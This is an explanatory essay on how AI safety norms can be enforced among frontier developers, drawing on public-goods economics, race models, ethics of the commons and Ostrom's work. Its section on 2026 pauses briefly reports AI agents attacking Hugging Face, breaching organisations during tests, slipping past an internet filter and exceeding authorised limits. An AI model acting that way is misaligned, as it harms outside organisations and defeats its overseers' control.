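# Private restraint, lawsuits or public rules: how norms of AI safety can be enforced when everyone shares the risk

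## What makes an AI risk a public good, and what does it mean to enforce a norm against it?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that single them out identify them by computing power and revenue. Researchers who study these models worry about accidents and misuse on a very large scale, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that acts outside its operators' control. A developer can lower the risk by testing a model before release, guarding it against theft or holding it back. These measures take money and time, and most of the people they protect will never buy anything from the developer.

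A norm is a shared rule about what one ought to do, whether or not it is also law. One norm of AI safety is "Test for dangerous abilities before release". Some developers may follow it because their leaders think it is right. Others may follow it only if rivals, courts, insurers or a government agency make it expensive to break. How much a society can leave to developers' own judgement depends on who gains from a precaution and who pays for it. Economists have fairly exact terms for describing this.

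### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding it. The usual example is factory smoke, which harms neighbours who have no say in the price the owner and customers agree on.

Plenty of harm from products is not of this kind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault to draw the line. Drivers who learn that a car has bad brakes buy another make or pay less for this one, and if the brakes fail they can sue. The manufacturer already has reason to look after them. A pedestrian in the car's path never chose the make and has no purchase to withhold, so that harm is an externality. (Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, is one attempt to make the manufacturer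 count the pedestrian too.)

The same distinction applies to AI. A firm whose customer-service model insults callers can cancel the contract or go to court, which gives the developer a reason to prevent the problem. We therefore don't need the two concepts that matter most below, the public good and the open-access resource, to explain harm to a paying customer. Customers put less pressure on AI developers than on carmakers, as Askell and colleagues point out, because buyers can hardly judge the safety of a neural network for themselves. Outsiders lack even this weak protection. When a court system buys a tool that scores defendants before trial, for example, the defendants bear its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims are usually not customers of the companies involved, and adds that companies have less reason to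 invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

An example with invented figures shows how large the gap can be. Each of five developers can spend $100 million a year on a precaution that cuts its own yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would do $50 billion of harm. The developer that caused it would bear $2 billion of this (4%), and everyone else would bear the other $48 billion.

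The standard way to judge such a precaution comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm. Society does best when the total *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. A developer that looks only to its own accounts minimises the same sum with its own share of the harm in place of *h*. For one developer and one year, the totals are:

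| | Society: precaution plus expected harm | Developer: precaution plus its own expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $0 + $1,000 million = $1,000 million | $0 + $40 million = $40 million |
| With the precaution | $100 million + $500 million = $600 million | $100 million + $20 million = $120 million |

So the precaution is worth $500 million to society and $20 million to the developer, and it costs $100 million. A developer that counts only its own losses does not buy it, even if it has no false beliefs or ill will. By the table's figures, a remedy would change that decision if it made the developer bear more than 20% of the harm instead of 4%, or if it raised the developer's expected cost of skipping the precaution by more than $80 million a year.

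Real developers differ from the one in the example, and not all in the same direction. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case, say they do not find it plausible, and warn that describing companies this way can make them more like the description. Developers also share the risk they create. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, complained of "privatized profits but socialized harms" but added that every developer's employees are at risk from every other developer's recklessness. This is some reason to put the developer's share above zero, but not anywhere near 20%, since the people who work at a handful of companies are a tiny part of the population that a disaster would hit.

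Competition discourages safety work. If that work delays a model, the developer loses competitive position as well as the $100 million. Askell and colleagues argue that when one company cuts back on safety to move faster, its rivals' expected positions worsen, which gives them a reason to cut back too. They note that this assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, which does not exist in some industries.

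The harm in the example is also relatively small. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and $50 billion of damage is far short of that. For harms on that scale, it is doubtful whether multiplying a probability by a sum of money still makes sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the economist Martin Weitzman and others, who argue that when uncertainty about a catastrophe is deep, ordinary expected-value calculations are unreliable and understate the case for precaution.

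### Why lower risk is a public good

Strictly speaking, the risk is a public bad, and reducing it is the public good. Nobody can be excluded from a public good, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If a developer in California prevents a man-made pandemic, a farmer in Bolivia is as safe from it as the developer's shareholders, and the farmer's safety does not reduce theirs.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by these two properties. An oil reserve is a private good, since its owner can fence it off and each barrel can be burned only once. A satellite network is a "club good", since the operator can shut out people who do not pay, but an extra subscriber does not weaken the signal. Ocean fish are a common-pool resource, since nobody can keep the boats away and every catch leaves fewer fish. A common-pool resource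 is called an open-access resource when no rule limits its use. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war are public goods, and so is a low risk of an AI catastrophe.

Public goods are prone to free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for. If all five developers in the example go without the precaution, and their accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 9.6%. If four of them pay for it and the fifth does not, the chance is about 5.9%, so the fifth developer gets most of the improvement without paying. Spending its own $100 million would lower the chance further, to 4.9%, but most of that benefit would go to other people.

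One party may sometimes gain so much from a public good that it will provide all of it regardless of what others do. The economist Mancur Olson called such a party a "privileged group". No developer in the example gains nearly enough to qualify, since each bears only 4% of the harm, but Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might. They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good can suggest that the whole world owes a share of the effort, when a few companies and states create most of the risk.

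Published safety research is also a public good, but the remedy is different. *The limits of liability*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), separates two market failures that discussions of AI often merge. In the first, a developer that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on others, and the law can make it pay for that. In the second, companies do too little safety research because every laboratory can use a published finding without leaving less for the rest, and it is hard to keep a finding secret for long while using it. Weil proposes prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy to make up the shortfall.

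Sanctions fit badly here because there is no breach to punish. A court can ask whether a developer skipped a known test, but it can hardly ask which developer should have made a discovery that nobody made. Forcing companies to share results could even backfire because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, companies may invest less in advances that they must pay for and then give away.

It is unclear how public this research can be, because much safety work also makes models more capable. Better tools for seeing what happens inside a model help the people who supervise it, but may also help those who want to build a riskier one, so companies and governments have reasons to keep such tools to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues list work that can be separated more easily from capability, including shutdown mechanisms, access controls and plans for responding to incidents. The case for subsidising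 and publishing is simplest for this kind of work. Funders of other safety research have to consider what else the results would make possible.

### The reputation that developers share

The AI industry's reputation is more like a fishery. Every AI company, including a new entrant, benefits from public trust in AI, and any one of them can deplete it.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, the management scholars Barnett and King (2008) call this a "reputation commons". Outsiders cannot see clearly what goes on inside a firm, so they judge it partly by what they learn about similar firms. Barnett and King cite evidence from the stock market. One study found that when a drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell by 1% as a group. Another estimated that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after someone poisoned packets of Tylenol. After the accident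 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the shares of electric utilities fell across the industry, and when Barnett and King wrote, almost thirty years later, American regulators had approved no new nuclear plant since. The founding chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety body said that "each licensee [plant operator] is a hostage of each other licensee."

Barnett and King grant that a shared reputation is only partly like a fishery. Fish stocks shrink a little with each catch, whereas a reputation can survive years of carelessness and then collapse after one event. For enforcement, who suffers the loss matters more. Damage to a shared reputation hurts the firms themselves, which gives them a selfish reason to restrain careless members, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the industry. A developer might protect the reputation well by preventing accidents that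 make headlines, and still do little about a danger that nobody has yet seen.

*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of the European chlorine industry, describes reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that the worst performer sets its level, rather than a resource that firms deplete. The term comes from a theory of how separate efforts combine, which matters for AI well beyond reputation.

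### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the amount of a public good may equal the sum of what each person contributes, the smallest contribution, or the largest. Economists had long assumed it was always the sum. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three with a city under siege. If the city's safety depends on the total strength of a wall, every builder's work adds to it (sum). If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch counts (weakest link). If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters (best shot).

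AI has examples of each. The five developers in the running example are close to a sum: each has its own chance of an accident, and a precaution at any one of them lowers the total risk by about one percentage point, whatever the others do. Access to a dangerous ability is a weakest-link problem. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, so four careful developers offer little protection if the fifth is careless. Discovery is a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to prove that a model will behave as intended, it does no harm that the others failed to find one.

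Hirshleifer found that underprovision is a milder problem under weakest link than when contributions are summed, even though a single careless party can undo everyone's work. Nobody can free-ride, because a party that does less than the others lowers the level for itself too. The problem is worse under best shot, where each party can hope that someone else will act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. When the players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory. When they chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome.

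This seems to clash with the common view that weakest-link AI risks are the hardest to leave to voluntary choice. Varian's model resolves most of the conflict. Each party *i* values success at *v<sub>i</sub>*, bears a cost *c<sub>i</sub>* per unit of effort, and chooses its effort *x<sub>i</sub>* to maximize *P(F)v<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*. *P* is the probability of success, and *F* is the sum, the minimum (weakest link) or the maximum of everyone's efforts. If the parties are identical, voluntary effort under weakest link can reach the level that is best for the group. If they differ, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Each added party raises the chance of including one with very high costs, so larger groups are less reliable under weakest link, whereas they are more reliable when efforts are summed.

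Suppose, again with invented figures but separately from the running example, that thieves will steal a dangerous model from whichever of five developers guards it worst. The theft would do $50 billion of harm, and its yearly chance falls from 2% to 1% only if all five tighten their security, at $40 million each. Each developer would bear 10% of the harm, so better security is worth $50 million to it, and all five pay as long as each expects the others to. If one of them has older systems and would have to pay $60 million, it declines. The other four would then get nothing for their money, so they stop as well. The $10 million gap between that company's cost and its benefit has prevented a $500 million reduction in expected harm. The other four could in principle cover the gap, if they knew which company it was and believed what it told them about its costs.

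A second reason for worry lies outside Varian's model, which counts only the contributors as society. His finding that identical parties do the right amount therefore means the right amount for them. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who are not developers and contribute nothing to the protection. If the developers' share in the theft case is put back to 4%, the better security is worth $20 million to each of them, so none buys it, even if they are identical. The common view about weakest links therefore holds for AI because developers differ in their costs and outsiders bear most of the harm. The weakest-link structure alone would not be enough. When protection does depend on the weakest link, a rule that reaches four developers out of five may achieve almost nothing, whereas the same rule would achieve four fifths of what is possible for a risk that adds up across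 developers.

### What enforcement consists of

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage forests, fisheries and groundwater without a government forcing them to. As Barnett and King summarise her findings, users were able to protect a shared resource when they could negotiate common rules, observe whether others kept them, and enforce compliance. Any system of enforcement likewise needs someone to set the norm, someone to detect breaches, and someone to impose the sanction.

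Both private parties and public authorities can set a norm, detect breaches and punish them. A trade association or a legislature may write a safety standard, and a court sets one when it decides, after an accident, how much care was due. A rival, an employee, a hired auditor or a government inspector may discover a breach. An association can expel a company, customers can boycott it, and a public authority can fine it or withdraw its permission to operate. The law partly determines which of these tasks private parties can take on. Barnett and King note that American antitrust rules often forbid an industry body from controlling and punishing its members.

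The word "private" is confusing here because it has two meanings. In ethics, leaving a norm to private enforcement suggests leaving it to a person's own conscience. In law, private enforcement means that an injured person or another private party sues. Voluntary restraint here means keeping to a norm by one's own ethical choice, with no outside sanction. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, who made the "tragedy of the commons" famous, doubted that appeals to conscience could work for long. A successful private lawsuit, by contrast, ends with an order that the state will carry out by force. In peer enforcement, developers monitor and sanction one another without the state. In public enforcement, an authority such as an agency or an attorney general detects and punishes breaches.

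Most actual arrangements mix public and private enforcement, so calling a scheme one or the other explains little unless we know who does which task. In a private lawsuit, the victim notices the harm and starts the case, but a public court applies the standard and orders the payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that the state require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic risks, and that insurers then insist on minimum precautions.

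A failure in one task can undermine the others. The United States government once wanted chemical companies to pay for cleaning up toxic waste dumps but could not establish which companies had filled them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee, as Barnett and King recount. The fee raised money, but companies that had disposed of their waste properly also had to pay it, and a fee of this kind gives nobody a reason to be careful. In the running example, the developer's expected penalty for skipping the precaution must exceed $80 million a year. A fine slightly above that amount is enough if an inspector is certain to notice, but if the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine must exceed $800 million.

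## Can the norm be left to each developer's own ethics?

If developers followed safety norms because they thought it right, nobody would need inspectors, courts or fines. In the running example, modest concern for other people would be enough. The precaution costs the developer $80 million more than the developer gains from it, but everyone else gains $480 million. A developer that counts a dollar of harm to a stranger as 17 cents of harm to itself will therefore take the precaution.

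Restraint is harder when it means falling behind rivals. A developer that pauses training or holds back a finished model gives up revenue and influence, and its rivals may carry on. Philosophers debated whether anyone must make such a sacrifice long before AI companies faced the choice, mostly using the examples of overgrazed pastures and climate change.

### Must a developer hold back alone?

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave two arguments against relying on conscience. First, an appeal to conscience works only on people who have one. For example, if a society asks couples to have fewer children and only the conscientious comply, the others raise a larger share of the next generation. If children take after their parents, conscience slowly disappears. Second, people who hear the appeal expect open blame if they refuse, and suspect that others will privately think them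 fools if they agree. Hardin preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules such as taxes and parking fines, which most people accept because they bind everyone.

Conscience probably doesn't pass from parent to child in this way, but competition could have a similar effect on companies, and faster. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose investors and engineers to them, and the people building the most capable models will then increasingly be those who would not have paused. The developer can avoid these losses by giving up its scruples. Customers and staff who value caution create pressure in the other direction, and we can't tell from Hardin's argument which pressure is stronger.

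Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, accepts most of Hardin's analysis and concludes from it that nobody has a duty to hold back alone. A herder who takes one animal off a crowded pasture bears the whole loss and gets only a small fraction of the benefit, and someone else can put another animal in its place. The only reason to hold back is to save the pasture, and one herder cannot reasonably expect to do that alone. Johnson argues that the herder's duty is to work for a collective agreement, usually a law or a treaty, and to keep to it once it exists, even when the herder could cheat unnoticed.

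Johnson tests his argument on a case in which people each throw one pebble onto a pile that will crush an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, and refusing to throw one would not save the victim, so his argument seems to permit throwing. He replies that refusing usually requires little sacrifice, and that one person's refusal does not usually encourage others to throw more. Most important for him, people already share a rule against helping to kill the innocent, whereas the users of a newly overloaded pasture have no rule yet. If refusing would require a great sacrifice, Johnson is inclined to excuse the throw, though he admits to feeling "moral tension" about it.

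People already agree that no one should expose strangers to deadly danger for profit, but they have not agreed on how much testing is enough or when a company should stop.

A bigger difficulty is that Johnson excludes cases in which one user can do the damage alone. The running example is such a case, since any one developer's accident does its full harm whatever the other four do. On Johnson's reasoning, the developer is like a murderer, who cannot prevent other murders but must still not commit his own. His argument works much better for weakest-link risks. If four rivals already offer a model that will help with a biological weapon, the fifth developer protects hardly anyone by holding its own back. A company may therefore have to prevent its own accidents regardless of what others do, while its main duty about misuse that rival models already allow is to press for common rules.

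Johnson derives this duty from a general obligation to promote the common good, and says that nobody can specify exactly how much time and effort it requires. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with his analysis but adds a duty to take reasonable precautions against harms one would otherwise contribute to. The duty Kahn adds seems to fit frontier developers better, because they help create the danger and so can hardly treat work on common rules as charity.

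A pause also changes what rivals do. Suppose one of the five developers has already bought the precaution, which leaves it with a 1% yearly chance of an accident, and then stops work altogether. If the other four hurry and each raises its own chance by more than a quarter of a percentage point, the total risk goes up. If the pause instead persuades all four to buy the precaution, the total falls by about five percentage points, compared with one if they change nothing.

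Marion Hourdequin, another philosopher, thinks Johnson underrates the second possibility. She criticised him in a 2010 article and continued the exchange in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (Hourdequin 2011), arguing that people who cut their own emissions communicate something to others and can make the collective problem easier to solve. In her view, such problems are much more manageable among people who are inclined to cooperate and trust others to reciprocate than among the players of textbook game theory. She concludes that we need moral norms of individual restraint and should follow them ourselves.

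Johnson moved somewhat closer to her view in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011). He accepted a duty to make limited reductions to support organising, but still denied that anyone must cut their use to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. He had granted in 2003 that organisers may need to reduce their own use to convince others that they are sincere.

Some features of AI support Hourdequin's argument. Johnson's tragedy assumes that users can communicate only by using more or less of the resource, while five companies can talk to one another and watch one another's releases. But competition makes restraint harder in AI than in the case of carbon emissions. Johnson notes that nobody gains a new reason to emit carbon dioxide when someone else emits less, whereas a pause by one AI developer gives its rivals a reason to speed up and win customers.

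Hourdequin also defends restraint on grounds of integrity. In an interview with Marshall, in *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, she said that integrity might give her a reason to resign from a committee whose work was deeply at odds with her values, even if the committee then carried on as before. But she dislikes the phrase "individual unilateral reductions" and would rather people looked for ways to connect their own choices with wider change. For a developer, this suggests announcing a pause, giving the reasons and saying what would end it, since rivals cannot reciprocate a pause they do not know about.

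### Why a developer that fears disaster may still race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing.

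In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the second team gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. If the second team instead overtakes by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ, it gets almost *s* − Δ. It therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be safer than that without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), the chance falls to 60%. Once *e* is down to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

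Every team in this model wants to avoid a disaster, but they all run the risk anyway. Ethics can still help by lowering *e*, because a team that cares more about whether AI arrives safely than about who builds it has less reason to overtake the others. Extra teams can increase the risk, and surprisingly, better information about capabilities can too, which means that openness alone may not calm a race.

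In their paper on cooperation between AI developers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if all do, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting others, and a large loss if nobody cooperates. Invented payoffs show how these interact. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both hold back and 0 if both race. A company that races alone gets 8, and one that holds back alone loses 6. Holding back is then the better bet only for a company that thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. If a company that holds back alone loses 2 instead of 6, a probability above 50% is enough. If a company that races alone gets 12 instead of 8, racing is the better bet however much it trusts its rival, unless a sanction or its own conscience makes racing less attractive.

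It is tempting to think that a large enough shared loss would make everybody careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out a model in which it does not. Two players, which the paper mainly takes to be states, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The system is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy, and π is the chance that it is safe. The follower receives a share *S* of the value. If the system is unsafe, each player loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

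- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player would rather lead than follow when the upper line is larger than the lower one. Both lines contain (1 − π)*D*, which cancels, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice. The condition becomes (1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*, or *V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

Some invented numbers make this less abstract. Let the system be worth $50 billion, cost $10 billion and have a 90% chance of being safe, with nothing for the follower and a catastrophe that costs each player $1,000 billion. The leader expects to lose $65 billion (45 − 100 − 10) and the follower $100 billion. Each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. With the same cost and the same chance of safety, the thresholds are:

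| Value of the system above which... | Catastrophe costs each player $1,000 billion | Catastrophe costs each player $2,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| each player would rather lead than follow | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| the leader expects a gain | $122 billion | $233 billion |
| the two players together expect a gain | $233 billion | $456 billion |

The paper calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe makes it wider.

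The shared loss cancels out only because the follower's payoff is calculated for a case in which the rival has already deployed an equally dangerous system, so waiting does not reduce the danger. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, each player would wait, since deploying would bring a loss of $65 billion and waiting would bring none. *Strategic Preemption* describes a contrasting model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable when the cost of a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption* responds that once a race is under way, the default is that the rival accelerates.

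That is probably only partly true of AI companies. A rival six months behind cannot deploy the same system tomorrow, and six months of safety work might raise π. The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The threshold for racing rises with the follower's share, and if the two split the value equally, there is no reason to race. A state might fear losing its sovereignty to the winner, but a company that comes second can still sell its product. The loss is also not quite equal in the running example, where the developer that causes an accident bears $2 billion of the harm. The part of that $2 billion that its rivals escape would stay in the comparison.

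A more troubling result in the same paper is that the risk of catastrophe gives a developer a reason to hurry if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. With *S* = 0, the advantage of leading becomes π<sub>self</sub>*V* − *I* + *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>). The paper calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%, a $1,000 billion catastrophe adds $100 billion to the case for going first, which would justify deploying a system with no commercial value. The more a developer with this belief fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to race. *Strategic Preemption* attributes reasoning of this kind to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. At most one of them can be right, because they cannot each be safer than all the others.

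### Good intentions and independent mistakes

Suppose five developers no longer race each other and care only about the public. Each can release the same kind of unsafe model and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All five judge correctly with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore 41%, and the public bears the consequences of the most optimistic judgement.

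Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. It arises whenever several well-meaning parties can each take a step that affects everyone. To bring the group's risk back to 10% through better judgement alone, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 2%. Deferring to the group works far better. If the five release the model only when at least three of them judge it safe, the chance of a wrong release falls below 1%.

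That figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they are right or wrong together, and the chance is 10% with or without a vote. This objection to private conscience differs from Hardin's, which was that careless developers would drive out the careful ones. Here all five are careful, and the problem is that each acts on its own opinion. Bostrom and his co-authors think that people in this position have a moral reason to defer to one another. Doing so needs no government, but it does require developers to share their test results with rivals and to accept being outvoted.

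### What developers have done with their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. They averaged 17% in this area, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

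A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well companies protect their models, but they do show how much assurance rivals and the public could get from the promises. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know that others are doing so, and a promise nobody can check doesn't help it much.

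Plans for the most extreme risks looked worse. Grey and Segerie reproduce the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven AI companies in summer 2025. On preparedness for systems that match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D− and the other five companies an F. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral examiner, and the grades reflect its own view of adequate preparation.

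The clearest case of a developer dropping a promise is Anthropic's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the leader's position in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also fits Hardin's prediction, in that the company survived and its scruple did not. A defender could cite Johnson to argue that a company without a lead might achieve nothing by pausing alone except to hand the frontier to someone else. That defence is good for risks that any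 rival would create anyway, but weak for accidents that Anthropic itself might cause.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

A few months later, two developers did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for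 several weeks.

In September, OpenAI began a new and broader pause in training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to an agent that had slipped past a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

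These decisions cost money, and they count against the most pessimistic reading of the race models. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that "warning shots", disasters well short of ruin, will not slow a race, because the prize for winning remains. In 2026, much smaller events led two leading companies to stop some of their most valuable work, at least for weeks.

It is much less clear that ethics was the cause, because outside sanctions were also possible. The victims were other organisations, which could complain and perhaps sue. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating the leading developers. That inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026). A senator opened another inquiry in September. The managers may well have acted from conscience, but a manager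 who cared only about lawsuits and reputation would have had reason to do much the same.

An agent that ignores its limits endangers outsiders, but it is also a defective product that customers would not want near their own systems, so its developer has ordinary commercial reasons to fix it. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, probably the most expensive of these decisions, partly concerned such a fault. A pause would be better evidence of conscience if the developer made it before any incident, because of a danger mainly to people who were not its customers, and while a rival was catching up. None of these pauses meets all three conditions.

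The pauses are also weak evidence that restraint spreads in the way Hourdequin hopes. Anthropic paused some of its work in the same summer as OpenAI, but it had its own breaches to deal with. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume the training it had halted in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves that judgement to the company that most wants to resume.

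A group of employees tried another route in July 2026, when they issued a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Johnson's account of duty fits their position fairly well. An engineer who quietly declines to work on a model changes little, since a colleague can take over the task, just as a less scrupulous herder can take the place another gives up on the pasture. Johnson argues that organising is different because rivals cannot seize its benefits as they can seize unused resources. Employees who sign a letter also show managers and colleagues that others share their worry, which they would not do by refusing privately.

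A letter fulfils only the part of the duty that applies before an agreement exists. In Johnson's view, the obligation to hold back begins once a working scheme gives each party reason to expect the others to hold back too, and he thinks any successful scheme will include monitoring and sanctions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord. Whether either can assure developers that others will hold back depends on who checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

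## Can developers police one another?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared communities whose self-government lasted, sometimes for centuries, with others where it broke down, and looked for what the lasting ones had in common.

One of her cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose residents share summer pastures. Under a rule from 1517, a household may send to them only as many cows as it can feed through the winter with hay from its own land. The villagers count the cows at the start of summer anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depends on the number, and an extra cow is hard to hide. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many, and kept half of the fine.

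Ostrom drew eight conditions from cases like this one. Frontier AI does poorly on most of them:

| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who belongs and what they share | Partly. Few companies can train the largest models, but newcomers can appear, and no club of developers can bind a stranger who downloads an open model |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Hardly. Models change within months, and developers disagree about how much testing is enough |
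| Users can help to change the rules | Yes for developers, no for the outsiders who would bear most of the harm |
| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Only a beginning, at a few companies |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated breaches | No |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Hardly. Rivals argue in public or go to court |
| A state that lets users make their own rules | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
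| For large resources, small groups nested within larger ones | Hardly. American and Chinese developers have no common body with power over either |

The condition about penalties needs some adapting for AI. In the systems Ostrom studied, the first fine was often tiny. It mainly showed the offender and everybody else that someone was watching, since most people would keep the rules if others did too. A village can be this lenient because one extra cow does little lasting damage. A developer's first serious accident might be a catastrophe, so small early penalties make sense in AI only if they apply to skipped precautions, such as a missed test.

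A bigger difference is that the villagers who set the limit in Törbel are the people who lose if the pasture fails. Suppose the five developers in the running example consider a binding agreement to each buy the $100 million precaution. Each gains $20 million from the lower chance of its own accident. It gains from its rivals' care only if a rival's accident would also cost it some amount *L*, perhaps through lost public trust or a clampdown on the whole industry. Four rivals each cut their chance of an accident by one percentage point, so the agreement is worth $20 million + 4 × 1% × *L* to each member. This exceeds $100 million only if *L* is more than $2 billion, which is what a developer loses from its own accident.

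If a rival's accident costs each developer $500 million, each would pay $100 million under the agreement for a benefit of $40 million. All five would reject it, even if someone else enforced it for free. Above the $2 billion threshold, they would want the agreement, but each would still do better by cheating, so they would also need a penalty to deter cheating.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

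American nuclear operators were probably above such a threshold after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, because another accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other operators, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. They watch the staff at work, write a confidential report and grade the plant. In the period Rees describes, the chief executives then met privately once a year, and each could see how the others' plants had done. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The federal regulator, the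 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tightened its own supervision over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to INPO.

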